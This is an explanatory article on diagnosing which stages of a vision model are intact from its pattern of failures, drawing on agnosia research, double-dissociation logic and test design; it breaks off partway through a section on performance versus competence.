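# Inferring which processing stages of a vision model are intact from its pattern of failures

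## Processing stages, unfamiliar images and the idea of an intact stage

A vision model is a program that takes in an image and returns an answer about it, often just the name of the object in the picture. It processes the image in stages. Each stage is a layer, block or component that turns one internal description of the image into the next, and the pattern of activity that an image produces at a stage is the representation at that stage. When a model succeeds on some kinds of image and fails on others, researchers want to know which stages still work. One way to find out is to reason backwards from the failures, as neurologists have done with brain-damaged patients since the late nineteenth century.

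A network trained on photographs may name photographs of mugs and kettles correctly but fail on line drawings of the same objects. The fault could lie early, in the features the network extracts. Its detectors may respond to glaze, shading and reflections, which the drawings lack. Or the features could be fine and the fault could be in the step from features to names, which training fitted only to photographs. Either fault could produce the same score on the drawings.

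### The stages of a vision model

The stages of a convolutional neural network are easy to identify. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) describes the standard design. The first layer slides small filters over the image and produces one "feature map" per filter, a grid that records where the filter's pattern occurs. A pooling step then keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the map and makes it less sensitive to exact position. The network repeats these two steps several times and ends with fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before. The last layer has one unit per category. First-layer filters come to resemble small striped patches that respond to edges at one orientation, while units in later layers respond to parts of objects and eventually to things like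 whole faces. The readout is the part of a model that turns a representation into an answer.

A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every patch's vector with information from the other patches, using an operation called attention to compute how much weight to give each of them. A layer usually adds its result to the vector it received rather than overwriting it. An early layer's result can therefore remain in the vectors, largely unchanged, until a much later layer uses it, which makes it harder to assign a feature to a particular stage.

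A vision-language model (VLM) joins a vision encoder to a language model and writes answers to questions about images. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design as a chain of functions. The encoder E turns the image I into a sequence of vectors, X = E(I). A projector P maps these into the space that the language model uses for words, Z = P(X). The language model then generates the answer from Z and the text of the question. The encoder can be a convolutional network or a vision transformer, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so it can contain all the stages described above.

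The connector, the middle link in the chain, can lose information that the encoder captured. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) describes two dominant designs. In the Flamingo model, a "resampler" compresses the encoder's output into 64 vectors, and BLIP-2 has a similar component that produces 32. The LLaVA model instead passes every patch through a single linear layer, which is less likely to lose small details. It is unclear how much the choice matters. One group attributed large gains to a connector that preserves spatial layout, while another found that connector design had a nearly negligible effect compared with image resolution and the number of visual vectors. Some models also depart from the chain. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) mentions designs with fusion layers inside the language model, so that visual information enters at several depths.

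A VLM can also make errors when it writes its answer, a step that a network with one output unit per category doesn't have. The VLM may have all the information needed to identify a kettle and still write "teapot", because its language model mishandled the question or produced a more common answer instead of the one the image supports.

### Unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution input is an image that differs systematically from the images in the model's training set. A line drawing differs systematically from photographs because it has no texture or shading, and it has lines where a photograph has boundaries between surfaces. A badly lit photograph of a mug is hard, but it isn't out of distribution for a model trained on a large set of photographs, because many of them will be badly lit too. The same drawing can be out of distribution for a network trained only on photographs and probably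 ordinary for a VLM whose encoder was trained on a large part of the web. If the developer keeps the training data private, an outside tester can't be sure which case applies.

Lindsay's review covers several experiments that added noise, blur or occlusion to ordinary photographs. Accuracy usually fell further in convolutional networks than in people. Training on one kind of degradation made networks more robust to that kind, but not to new types of noise. The review also cites studies in which networks relied too much on texture and too little on shape. That finding makes trouble with drawings unsurprising, but it doesn't show which stage is responsible. A network could rely on texture because its features encode little else, or because its readout gives the shape features little weight.

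### What the inference borrows from neurology

Agnosia is a failure to recognise what one sees, when poor eyesight, memory loss or loss of language does not explain the failure. In 1890 Heinrich Lissauer described Gottlieb L., an 80-year-old salesman who had suddenly become unable to recognise common objects by sight, though he still knew them by touch or hearing. He had lost half his visual field but saw reasonably well in the other half. Lissauer concluded that his patient "perceived many things without comprehending them" (Bartolomeo, *Visual agnosia and imagery after Lissauer*, 2021).

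Lissauer divided recognition into two stages. As Riddoch and Humphreys (1987) summarise them, apperception constructs a perceptual representation of the object, and association maps that representation onto stored knowledge of it. Damage to the first stage causes apperceptive agnosia, and damage to the second causes associative agnosia. Of the two explanations for the model's failures on the drawings, poor features resembles damage to the first stage, and a poor link from features to names resembles damage to the second.

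Lissauer also tested patients by asking them to copy a picture. An apperceptive agnosic cannot copy it, while an associative agnosic can but still does not know what it shows. But a good copy is weaker evidence of normal perception than it seems. *Sensory Agnosias* (2011) describes a patient who copied a drawing of a carrot, including a stray line through it, apparently without noticing that the line did not belong. Associative agnosics tend to copy slavishly in this way. They also do best with real objects, worse with pictures and worst with line drawings, which is odd if their perception is normal and all three lead to the same internal description of the object. Lissauer did not expect pure cases of either kind.

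Later accounts have more stages. *Sensory Agnosias* describes one in which the brain first processes colour, motion, orientation and other attributes in parallel, then binds them into surfaces seen from the viewer's position, then builds a description of the object's structure that holds from any angle, and only then accesses stored knowledge. *Differentiation of Types of Visual Agnosia Using EEG* (Haigh, Robinson and colleagues, 2018) describes a third category between Lissauer's two, integrative agnosia, in which patients may copy and match objects but do so slowly and piece by piece because they have trouble grouping the parts into a whole. Some patients are still hard to classify. HJA, a much-studied patient, looks associative in some respects and apperceptive in others, and *Sensory Agnosias* notes that he does not fit easily into its scheme.

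The evidence for separate stages comes largely from dissociations, in which performance on one task is impaired while performance on another is spared. Hiraoka, Suzuki and colleagues (2009), in *Visual Agnosia for Line Drawings and Silhouettes*, report a case very similar to the network with the mugs. After a stroke, their patient could recognise real objects and photographs but not line drawings or silhouettes, and she could precisely copy drawings that she could not name. This single dissociation leaves open the possibility that drawings are simply harder to recognise.

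In a double dissociation, one case fails task A but passes task B, and another passes A but fails B. Cavina-Pratesi, Kentridge and colleagues (2010), in *Separate Processing of Texture and Form in the Ventral Stream*, tested two agnosic patients, DF and MS, on columns of three computer-generated objects. The patient had to say whether the top or bottom object was the odd one out, either in shape or in surface texture, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

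| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| DF | 35 of 75 (47%) | 50 of 75 (67%) |
| MS | 98 of 135 (73%) | 68 of 135 (50%) |
| Three controls of similar age | 71–85% | 63–71% |

Each patient was at chance on one task and within the range of the controls on the other. The result was less clear when Cavina-Pratesi and colleagues repeated the test inside a brain scanner. DF's texture score fell to 43 of 75, marginally above chance, and two of the three controls did no better than chance on texture. The scans still fitted the original pattern. DF showed texture-related activity in a region towards the middle of the brain and no shape-related activity in the lateral occipital cortex, where her damage lies, while MS showed the reverse.

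### Three meanings of "intact"

Calling a stage intact on drawings may mean that the information is present there, that it is sufficient for the task, or that the model uses it. A toy version of the mug-and-kettle network shows how some of these can be true without the others. Suppose one of its stages has two units. The first encodes surface and is +1 for glazed ceramic, −1 for steel, and 0 if the picture shows no surface. The second encodes outline and is +1 for an object without a spout and −1 for an object with one. The representations are as follows, with surface first and outline second.

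| | Photograph | Drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | (+1, +1) | (0, +1) |
| Jug | (+1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Kettle | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

A simple example is a network that can give only two names, "mug" and "kettle". Its readout answers "mug" if the surface unit is positive and "kettle" if it is negative, and gives the outline unit no weight. Training on photographs would not penalise this rule, because surface alone sorts every photograph correctly. On drawings the surface unit is inactive, so the network performs at chance. The fault lies in the step from features to names, because the outline unit still separates mugs from kettles and a readout that relied on it would name every drawing correctly.

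If jugs, which are ceramic and have a spout, are added to the task, the readout needs both units to sort the photographs. It can score "mug" as s + o, "jug" as s − o and "kettle" as −s − o, where s is the surface unit's activity and o is the outline unit's, and choose the label with the highest score. This classifies all the photographs and the drawn mugs correctly, but for a drawn jug or a drawn kettle the scores for "jug" and "kettle" tie at 1, so the choice between them is left to chance. This time the model has and uses the information that separates mugs from the rest, but that information is not enough for the task. Retraining the readout would not help, because the fault is in the features, which produce the same activity for a drawn jug and a drawn kettle.

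A claim that a stage is intact needs qualifying. Whether information counts as present at a stage depends on how powerful a decoder is allowed. The pixels of a drawing contain everything needed to name the object, since people can name it from the drawing, but nobody would call the pixels a working stage of recognition. Whether the information is sufficient depends on the task (the same two units suffice for two names but not for three) and on the kind of readout allowed.

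The same distinctions matter for patients. Haigh and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity from SM, an agnosic with damage to the right temporal lobe, while he looked at checkerboards that differed in coarseness and in the side of the screen they appeared on. A classifier could tell from the early activity which checkerboard he was looking at, but it did poorly on activity after 500 milliseconds. In a second patient, JW, whose damage is in the early visual cortex, accuracy was already low at around 100 milliseconds. SM's results are good evidence that his early activity carried information about the checkerboards, but much weaker evidence that it carried enough information to recognise an everyday object such as a kettle.

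Whether information can be used also depends on the task. DF could not describe the shape of a rectangle, but *Sensory Agnosias* reports that the distance between her thumb and finger was normal when she reached out to pick it up. Her motor system had information about shape that she could not use to recognise the object.

### Damage and never having learned

The vocabulary of intact and impaired stages comes from the study of patients who lost an ability they once had. *Assessing higher-order visual functions* describes agnosics as unable to identify by sight things that would once have been familiar to them. Gottlieb L., for example, had presumably recognised everyday objects for most of his eighty years. The photograph network, by contrast, has never named a drawing, and no part of it has been damaged. This is the main weakness in the analogy between patients and models, and it affects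 the inference in more than one place.

One difference between the patient and the network is the baseline. A clinician compares a patient with healthy people of the same age, assuming that the patient was once like them. The natural comparison for the network is its own performance on photographs, so "intact" has to mean that a stage does for drawings what it does for photographs. That standard is reasonable, but it measures how far an ability extends rather than whether it survived damage.

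The other is the assumption that the rest of the system is normal. A neurologist takes a patient's spared abilities as evidence of a healthy adult system with a part missing. That inference is risky when the system developed differently from the start. Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois (2021), in *From Action to Cognition*, report the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith's view that seemingly intact performance in a developmental disorder does not show that a module is preserved, because the person may reach the same score through a different cognitive organisation. Similarly, a network that passes a test on drawings may have done so in a way the tester did not have in mind.

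So developmental cases are probably the closer human parallel. Some people have agnosia, presumably from birth, with no obvious neurological damage. Selective failures do seem to occur among them, though the evidence is uneven. Gerlach and Starrfelt (2024), in *Evidence for a Classical Dissociation between Face and Object Recognition*, studied 21 people with developmental prosopagnosia, a lifelong difficulty in recognising faces, and found that face and object recognition dissociated. In their earlier sample of ten, both were impaired and the impairments were associated.

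A model, like a patient, can lose an ability. For example, a network that named drawings correctly might become unable to after further training on photographs alone, and its performance can then be compared with what it did before. Ordinarily, though, a model that fails on unfamiliar images has no earlier success to compare with, and it is more useful to ask how much of the model would have to change for it to succeed. A study of photographs and drawings addressed this question by retraining stages one at a time.

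## When a pattern of failures points to a stage

Before retraining anything, a researcher can ask how much the failures alone show about the stages. The answer depends on how the stages connect. The simplest assumption is that they form a chain, in which each stage receives the output of the stage before it and nothing else. With two stages f₁ and f₂ and a readout r, an image x leads to an answer in three steps:

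h₁ = f₁(x), h₂ = f₂(h₁), answer = r(h₂).

If a drawn jug and a drawn kettle produce the same h₁, they also produce the same h₂ and the same answer, however good the later stages are.

### What a later stage cannot recover

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, extends this to partial losses. Mutual information measures how much a representation reduces uncertainty about something else, such as the category c of the object in the picture. With four equally likely categories, a representation that settles the category carries 2 bits of information about it, and one that narrows the choice to two carries 1 bit. In a chain,

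MI(c; x) ≥ MI(c; h₁) ≥ MI(c; h₂).

We can prove this by splitting the information that h₁ and h₂ jointly carry about c in two ways, as MI(c; h₁) + MI(c; h₂ given h₁) or as MI(c; h₂) + MI(c; h₁ given h₂). Since h₂ depends on the image only through h₁, it adds nothing about c once h₁ is known, so MI(c; h₂ given h₁) is zero. MI(c; h₁ given h₂) cannot be negative, so MI(c; h₁) is at least as large as MI(c; h₂). The same steps give the inequality between x and h₁.

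A similar result holds for accuracy and needs no information theory. Any readout r of h₂ is also a readout of h₁, namely r(f₂(h₁)). The best accuracy any readout could reach from h₁ is therefore at least the best one could reach from h₂, which is at least the model's own accuracy. If a model names 85% of a set of drawings correctly, every stage carries enough information to support 85% accuracy. This is only interesting if the model could not have scored 85% without the drawings, for instance by always naming the most common object. A low score shows only that information was missing or went unused somewhere between the image and the answer.

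The inequality limits the amount of information, not its form. A simple readout may well classify objects more accurately from h₂ than from h₁, because the second stage has put the information into a form that the readout can use. A sufficiently powerful readout would do at least as well from h₁ as from h₂.

A skip connection carries the output of one stage past the next, so the readout might receive h₁ as well as h₂. The second stage could then lose information that the readout still gets directly from h₁, so the inequality can fail if we count only h₂. It holds again if we count everything that crosses the cut between stages, which here is the pair (h₁, h₂). For this argument, then, a stage has to end at a cut through the whole network, and a box on a diagram may not end at one.

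In a vision transformer, the cut must include the vectors of all the patches, and each vector's full value, not just what the latest layer added to it. In a VLM that receives the image before the question, a cut inside the language model must also include the vectors for the words of the question, because these may already contain information from the patches. If the VLM feeds visual information into the language model at several depths, the cut must also include the encoder's output.

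### Three stages and four tests

Suppose a network is a strict chain of three stages. The first records local features, which are the edges and their orientations at each place in the image. The second groups these into the outline of an object, and the third names the object. A tester gives the network four tests: naming photographs, naming drawings, deciding whether two unfamiliar outline shapes match, and deciding whether two lines have the same orientation. Assume that naming needs all three stages, matching shapes needs the first two, and comparing lines needs only the first. Assume also that whatever carries out the comparisons works. Now suppose one stage at a time fails on line images but still works on photographs.

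| Stage that fails on line images | Naming photographs | Naming drawings | Matching unfamiliar shapes | Comparing line orientations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local features | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Grouping into shape | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Naming | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

If the stage also failed on photographs, the network would fail to name them, and the other three columns would stay the same.

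No two rows are alike, so under these assumptions the pattern identifies the faulty stage. But a general decline could produce the same rows without a fault in any particular stage, because the rows are nested. The network fails to name drawings in all of them, to match shapes in two, and to compare lines in one. Suppose every stage gets somewhat worse on line images, and that naming drawings is the hardest of the three line tests and comparing orientations the easiest. A mild decline would then make the network fail only at naming drawings, a larger one would make it fail at matching shapes too, and a severe one would make it fail all three.

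### Good naming with poor line comparison

Some VLMs name drawings well but compare lines badly on tests designed for patients. No row of the table has this combination. In the chain above, an early fault can't explain it, even though comparing two lines looks like the more elementary task, because a network whose local features fail on lines cannot name drawings either. If a model shows this combination, at least one of the assumptions behind the table is wrong.

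*Double Dissociation*, a 2010 paper by the philosopher Martin Davies, describes a similar surprise in memory research around 1970. In the leading models, new material reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so damage to short-term memory should have impaired both. KF, a patient with a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits he had just heard, but he committed new material to long-term memory normally. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard this, he replied that it was "theoretically impossible". The case shifted support to models with a route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store.

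A vision model might also bypass a stage on some tasks. Comparing the orientations of two long lines may require grouping, because the network has to join many local edge responses into one line before it has a single orientation to compare. If grouping fails but the network can name a drawn zebra directly from its stripes, it will be good at naming and poor at comparing lines, even though its local features are intact.

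Naming objects may also need less precise features than comparing line orientations does. Suppose the local features record orientation only to the nearest 30 degrees. The 90-degree side of a mug and the 60-degree spout of a kettle get different codes, so the network can tell the objects apart. Lines at 50 and 65 degrees both get the code 60, and no later stage can recover the difference. In this case an early stage causes the failure to distinguish the lines, even though it is sufficient for naming.

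The comparison can also fail after the shared stages. Suppose the representation records the orientations of two lines without error as a and b, with +1 for vertical and −1 for horizontal. The readout computes a weighted sum, s = ua + vb + k, and answers "same" if s is positive and "different" otherwise. The scores for the two matching pairs, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2k, and so do the scores for the two mismatched pairs. For the readout to get all four pairs right, the first total would have to be positive and the second zero or less. The totals are equal, so the readout gets at least one pair wrong, however precise the features are.

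A tester can begin to separate these explanations with further questions. If precision is the limit, accuracy should recover when the lines differ by a larger angle. If the model fails only at comparing, it should still report the orientation of a single line correctly. If naming bypasses grouping, the model should still name a drawing after the tester cuts it into pieces and rearranges them.

### One resource or two

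Shallice uses the term "resource artefact" for a dissociation that arises only because one task is more demanding than the other. His example, which Davies quotes from a 1988 book, is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would conclude from this that the brain has separate systems for the two. A resource here is anything that damage reduces and whose loss never improves performance on either task. In a vision model, it might be the precision of the features the network extracts from line images.

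Some patterns cannot come from a single resource. Suppose that three models have the following percentages correct on tasks A and B.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40 | 85 |
| Model Y | 80 | 50 |
| Model Z | 80 | 90 |

Models X and Y form a crossed pattern, in which each is better than the other on one task. Y beats X by 80 to 40 on task A, and X beats Y by 85 to 50 on task B. If both tasks depended on one resource, and more of it never lowered a score, then one of the models would score at least as high as the other on both tasks. Neither does, so the two tasks can't depend on one resource in this way.

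A single resource can explain the scores of models X and Z, including X's 45-point gap between tasks A and B, which looks like a striking dissociation. If X has one unit of the resource and Z has two, the scores fit as long as the second unit raises performance on A from 40 to 80 and on B from 85 to 90.

Two cases can each do better on a different task even when damage to a single resource explains both. Shallice described one task on which performance holds up under modest damage and then collapses, and another on which it declines steadily. With invented numbers, a mildly damaged patient might score 90 on the first and 70 on the second, and a severely damaged patient 20 and 40. Their best tasks differ, but the first patient beats the second on both, so different amounts of damage to one resource can explain the scores. Patients should therefore be compared with each other on each task,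 and Shallice required the differences on both tasks to be statistically significant.

DF and MS, the two agnosic patients tested on shape and texture, meet this standard. If we treat the trials as independent, a standard test of two proportions gives a z-score of about 3.7 for MS's lead on shape and 2.3 for DF's lead on texture, against the usual threshold of 1.96, so the crossing depends on one clear difference and one fairly modest one.

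The proof rules out a single resource behind both tasks, but it does not show that each task has its own stage. Davies describes a system in which both tasks use the same two modules, but one module matters more for task A and the other for task B. Suppose such a system scores 85 on A and 90 on B when undamaged. Partial damage to one module could lower the scores to 40 and 85, and partial damage to the other could lower them to 80 and 50. This is the pattern of models X and Y, even though both modules serve both tasks. The two resources also do not have to be distinct units. Shallice pointed out that two patients with blind patches at different places in the visual field form a double dissociation, but nobody thinks the cells for each place make up a separate system.

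The proof also assumes that more of the resource never worsens performance. A network's reliance on texture might violate this assumption, because stronger reliance could make the network better at naming photographs but worse at matching outlines. Two settings of a single parameter would then give a crossed pattern. Davies cites simulations of reading in which Christopher Kello and colleagues found something similar by varying one number, a multiplier on the input to the network's middle layer. At low values the network did better on novel items than on exceptions to the usual rules, and at high values it did the reverse.

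Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a criterion for this case called reversed association, which they define as any nonmonotonic relation between two tasks. Detecting it requires at least three conditions. Suppose that the scores on task A are 40, 60 and 80, and the scores on task B in the same conditions are 50, 80 and 60. As A rises, B rises and then falls. If a single process governs both tasks, and each task either always improves or always worsens as the process becomes more efficient, then the scores on A order the conditions by the efficiency of that process. B would have to rise throughout or fall throughout, so a single process of this kind could not produce these scores.

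Researchers disagree about how much more follows. Dunn and Kirsner held that a reversed association appears only when the underlying processes are independent. In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij gave a counterexample in which two linked processes produce a reversed association. The first process has efficiency p and the second has efficiency −p², so the second gets worse as the first gets better. A task whose score is the sum of the two, p − p², improves until p reaches 0.5 and then declines, even though raising either efficiency alone would always raise the score. Another task that depends only on p keeps improving, so the association between the two tasks reverses.

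This matters for a chain of stages, where grouping depends on the quality of the local features and it is not natural to assume the stages are independent. If better features always mean better grouping, and improving either always helps both tasks, the two stages behave like one resource. A crossed pattern then shows that the cases differ in something besides the quality of the local features.

### Double dissociations without modules

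Several researchers have built networks that produce double dissociations without containing a module for either task. David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) examines a network that pronounces written words by way of their meanings. Davies explains that the forward connections produce a first approximation to a word's meaning, and recurrent connections then refine it by feeding activity back. Concrete words have more features of meaning than abstract ones, and the network learned to settle more strongly on the meanings of concrete words. Removing 20% of the forward connections severely impaired its reading of abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the recurrent connections impaired its reading of concrete words more than abstract ones. Every connection helped process both kinds of word, so a neuropsychologist who inferred separate modules for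 abstract and concrete words would have been wrong.

In 1968 Iwai and Mishkin reported the effects of lesions at different points along the ventral stream in monkeys, the pathway from the back of the brain into the temporal lobe that serves object recognition. Monkeys with lesions towards the back were slower to relearn the difference between a plus sign and the outline of a square, while those with lesions towards the front were slower to learn eight pairs of objects at once. Iwai and Mishkin took this to mean that the back of the pathway handles perception and the front handles memory.

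Cowell, Bussey and Saksida, in *Functional Dissociations within the Ventral Object Processing Pathway*, reproduced the result with a network that has no such division. It has three layers of 496 units each, and every layer learns in the same way which stimuli lead to a reward. Units in the first layer respond to combinations of two features, those in the second to combinations of three, and those in the third to combinations of four. Deleting the first layer did the most harm to relearning the simple patterns, which had two features each, and deleting the third did the most harm to learning the objects, which had four.

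Two further simulations supported complexity as the explanation. When the stimuli had three features, deleting the middle layer did the most harm. When the network had to learn just one pair of four-feature stimuli, deleting the third layer still did the most harm, so the effect did not depend on having many pairs to remember.

Both models give strong reason to doubt the labels that researchers attach to a dissociation, but much less reason to doubt that different parts were damaged. In the monkey model, deleting different layers does produce the double dissociation, and those layers do contribute differently, but it would be a mistake to call one of them "memory". Likewise, a vision model that fails to compare lines may lack features of the right precision rather than a mechanism for comparing. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023) explain in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*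 that Shallice himself preferred a notion of functional difference looser than strict modularity, in which one system can work without the other, though perhaps less efficiently.

The stages of the monkey model do not form a chain. Each layer receives the input directly and connects directly to the output, so deleting the first layer does not affect the third. In a strict chain, the same deletion would have ruined both tasks. Cowell and colleagues gave each layer direct connections partly for simplicity, but they also point to connections in the brain that skip a stage, such as those from the first visual area to the third.

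Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, raised a different worry, that a double dissociation can arise by chance. Their network had one middle layer of 200 units and learned to form English plurals and past tenses, both regular (house, houses) and irregular (mouse, mice). They made 1,065 copies of one trained network and removed a different random 3% of the connections from each. Although the damage was equally severe every time, some copies did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, and others did the reverse. A few did better than the undamaged network on some category, which violates the assumption that losing a resource never helps.

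Part of this variation arises because the undamaged network got only 20 of the 26 irregular nouns right, so each noun was worth five percentage points of that baseline. But Juola and Plunkett's main argument still holds. They compare the researcher to a neurologist in an emergency ward, where most head injuries produce nothing remarkable and the unusual cases are published in journals. Someone who examines enough damaged systems will find both halves of a double dissociation in the tails of one distribution. The same is true of someone who searches hundreds of models, or hundreds of kinds of image, for a striking contrast.

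### Dissociations as evidence between hypotheses

Davies accepts that these networks refute the rule "from a double dissociation, infer separate modules". His reply is that cognitive neuropsychology never needed the rule. Researchers there do what other scientists do and look for the best explanation of their evidence, a view for which he cites Max Coltheart, one of the field's founders. A double dissociation then supports one stated hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more probable under the first. Bayes' theorem gives the exact form:

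odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under hypothesis 1 ÷ its probability under hypothesis 2).

The random-damage results supply one of these probabilities. In a larger study that Davies discusses, Plunkett and Bandelow removed 1% of the connections from each of 13,720 copies of a single-route network. "Intact" meant at least 95% of the original performance and "impaired" meant at most 50%. 126 copies were intact on regular verbs and impaired on irregular ones, and one copy showed the reverse. The chance that two copies drawn at random form a double dissociation is 2 × (126 ÷ 13,720) × (1 ÷ 13,720), or about 1.3 in a million, the figure Davies gives.

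The calculation leaves out two things needed to judge how strongly it counts against a single route. First, Davies notes that a comparison needs the same figure for a network with two routes, and he only suggests how one might obtain it. Second, the calculation assumes that somebody drew two copies at random. A researcher who examined all 13,720 and reported the best pair would have found a double dissociation with a single route, as Plunkett and Bandelow did, so the probabilities have to account for how the cases were found. The imbalance between the two halves of the dissociation is also informative. Plunkett and Bandelow argue that a single route would make one half much rarer than the other, while separate routes give no reason to expect this.

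Coltheart's version of the reply explicitly assumes, among other things, subtractivity, which means that brain damage can impair or delete components of the normal system but cannot add new ones. Deleting connections from a network satisfies this assumption by construction, at least until the network is trained further. The assumption is harder to apply to the photograph network, which nobody has damaged. McClelland and Lupyan (2003), in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, urge particular caution about developmental cases, because different anomalies of development can produce contrasting deficits in a single system.

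Competing hypotheses may also explain the same double dissociation equally well. Some patients misread irregular words such as "pint" but can read made-up words, and others show the reverse. Coltheart's computer model of reading has a separate route for each kind of word. In a rival model, one route goes from spelling through meaning to sound, and the other goes directly from spelling to sound and can learn irregular words as well as regular ones. The number of irregular words the direct route learns varies between readers, depending on how much they rely on the route through meaning.

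The argument between the two therefore turned to other patients, who still read irregular words normally despite an impaired grasp of word meanings. The rival model's defenders suggest that these patients' direct route had learned more before the injury. Coltheart calls this explanation circular, because there may be no independent evidence of what the route had learned. With artificial networks, a researcher can at least train the same design several times and check how the division of labour between routes varies.

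Nick Chater is more sceptical than Davies about double dissociation as a general principle, but his practical advice is similar. He recommends judging each link between a deficit and a proposed design on its merits. On this view, a single dissociation can be informative if a particular model has trouble producing it. KF's case was informative before anyone paired it with its opposite, because it should have been impossible under the leading models of memory.

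The network that fails to name drawings might have a fault in grouping, at least on drawings, or in naming. Suppose it matches unfamiliar outline shapes well, and a researcher puts the probability of this at 0.1 if grouping fails and 0.6 if naming fails. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, a fault in naming is now six times as likely as a fault in grouping. But the network might match shapes by checking how far their pixels overlap, which needs no grouping. With this shortcut, the probability of good matching might be 0.6 even if grouping fails, and the result would no longer favour either hypothesis. Rotating one shape of each pair would remove the overlap and make the test informative again.

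## Designing tests and showing that failures are selective and consistent

Much of test design is removing shortcuts, such as the pixel overlap in the shape-matching test. A careless design can easily produce a false dissociation, which is a gap between two scores that comes from the tests rather than from the model's stages.

### Building the tests

A tester should change one property of the image at a time. A photograph of a mug and a line drawing of it differ in colour, texture, shading and usually background. If a network names only the photograph, the tester may conclude that it cannot recognise outlines, even if it actually fails on any object against plain white. The tester can separate these possibilities with a series of images: the photograph, the same photograph in grey, the object cut out on white, its silhouette and its edges. Background can matter a great deal. *MindSet* (Biscione,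 Montero and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that in Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict the brain activity and behaviour of primates, predictions for two visual areas depended largely on the scenes behind the objects.

The answer format should stay the same across tasks. Suppose a VLM chooses an object's name from 16 options but judges two lines as "same" or "different". If it finds the correct answer on one trial in five and guesses at random on the rest, it will score 25% on naming (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/16) and 60% on comparing (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/2). Comparing will look relatively spared even though the two abilities are equally poor. Giving both tasks two options removes the gap. Free-text answers can also lower naming scores more than comparison scores, because a scoring program may mark "pitcher" wrong for a jug, while "same" has few synonyms.

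Matching the difficulty of the tasks guards against Shallice's resource artefact. Without matching, slightly imprecise features could look like a specific fault in comparing lines. The tester can vary the difficulty within each task, from lines 45 degrees apart to lines 5 degrees apart, and from common objects to rare ones. A fair comparison then uses levels at which a reference group scores about the same on both tasks.

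Each test also needs an easy version with the same wording, layout and answer options, so that a misread question isn't mistaken for a perceptual fault. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that the incidental demands of a task can mask a model's abilities. For line comparison, the easy version could show two lines 90 degrees apart. A pass is good evidence that the model understood the instruction, but not proof, because lines at right angles form a distinctive shape, like a T or an L, that the model might recognise without comparing orientations.

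The images should also be new to the model. A VLM trained on the web has probably seen the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, along with text explaining that the lines are equal. It may answer correctly from memory but fail on new pairs of lines, so a tester who used only the familiar image could wrongly conclude that its ability to compare lengths is intact. The tester can check for this by making one line longer and seeing whether the model still calls them equal. For object naming, *LAION-C* (2025) provides a benchmark intended to be out of distribution even for models trained on web-scale data.

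### What MindSet: Vision supplies

Biscione and colleagues built the MindSet: Vision toolbox to make controlled tests easy to run. It contains image sets for 30 psychological findings on low- and mid-level vision, visual illusions, and shape and object recognition. Most of the ready-made sets have around 5,000 images per condition. Testers can generate new sets by editing a text file that sets the image size, background, line colour and other properties, and the program records the parameters of every image it draws. They can therefore change one parameter while holding the others fixed, and use images that no model has seen.

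Several test sets alter the same line drawings. One replaces the lines with dots, and another breaks them into short segments. People still identify these objects easily because they group the fragments into contours. If a model names the original drawings correctly but not the dotted ones, it can match drawings to names, so a failure of grouping is a plausible explanation. Another set flips the top part of each object left to right, which disrupts the overall shape but preserves most local features. People do much worse on these images, while networks typically do about as well as before.

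The toolbox includes scripts for three kinds of test. The first has the network classify unfamiliar images into categories it already knows. The second measures how similar the network's representations of two images are. The third trains a small decoder on a frozen stage of the network to report a property such as the size of a circle. Only the classification test relies on the model's answers alone.

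Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks on 9 of the experiments. The networks showed some human-like effects, such as treating a partly hidden shape as though it continued behind the object in front. They consistently failed to show the Müller-Lyer illusion, and they were less sensitive than people to the relations between an object's parts. None came close to human accuracy on altered drawings, which people name correctly over 90% of the time. The main results for the similarity and decoder tests come from whichever layer of each network showed the largest effect. This makes a human-like effect easier to find, so the successes are weaker evidence than the failures.

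The toolbox does not include human scores for the 30 experiments, so a tester cannot use it alone to match two tasks for difficulty. Biscione and colleagues reply that the direction of each effect in people is well established, and that a single set of human scores would encourage researchers to compete on it instead of designing new experiments.

### Performance and competence

Even a well-built test can underestimate a model. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, separates competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when tested. Infants look longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so they seem to expect objects to fall. They may drop their toys because of poor motor control rather than ignorance of gravity. Testing around a limitation can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees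 may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

Firestone draws three rules for comparing people and machines fairly from experiments on image recognition. One is to give machines human limitations. Changes to an image that are too small for people to see can alter a network's answer. When Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks, the changes that turned "cat" into "dog" also made the image look doglike to people. Another is to give people the machine's limitations. Some networks label abstract patterns "crossword puzzle", but they must pick a label from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from the same labels, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance.

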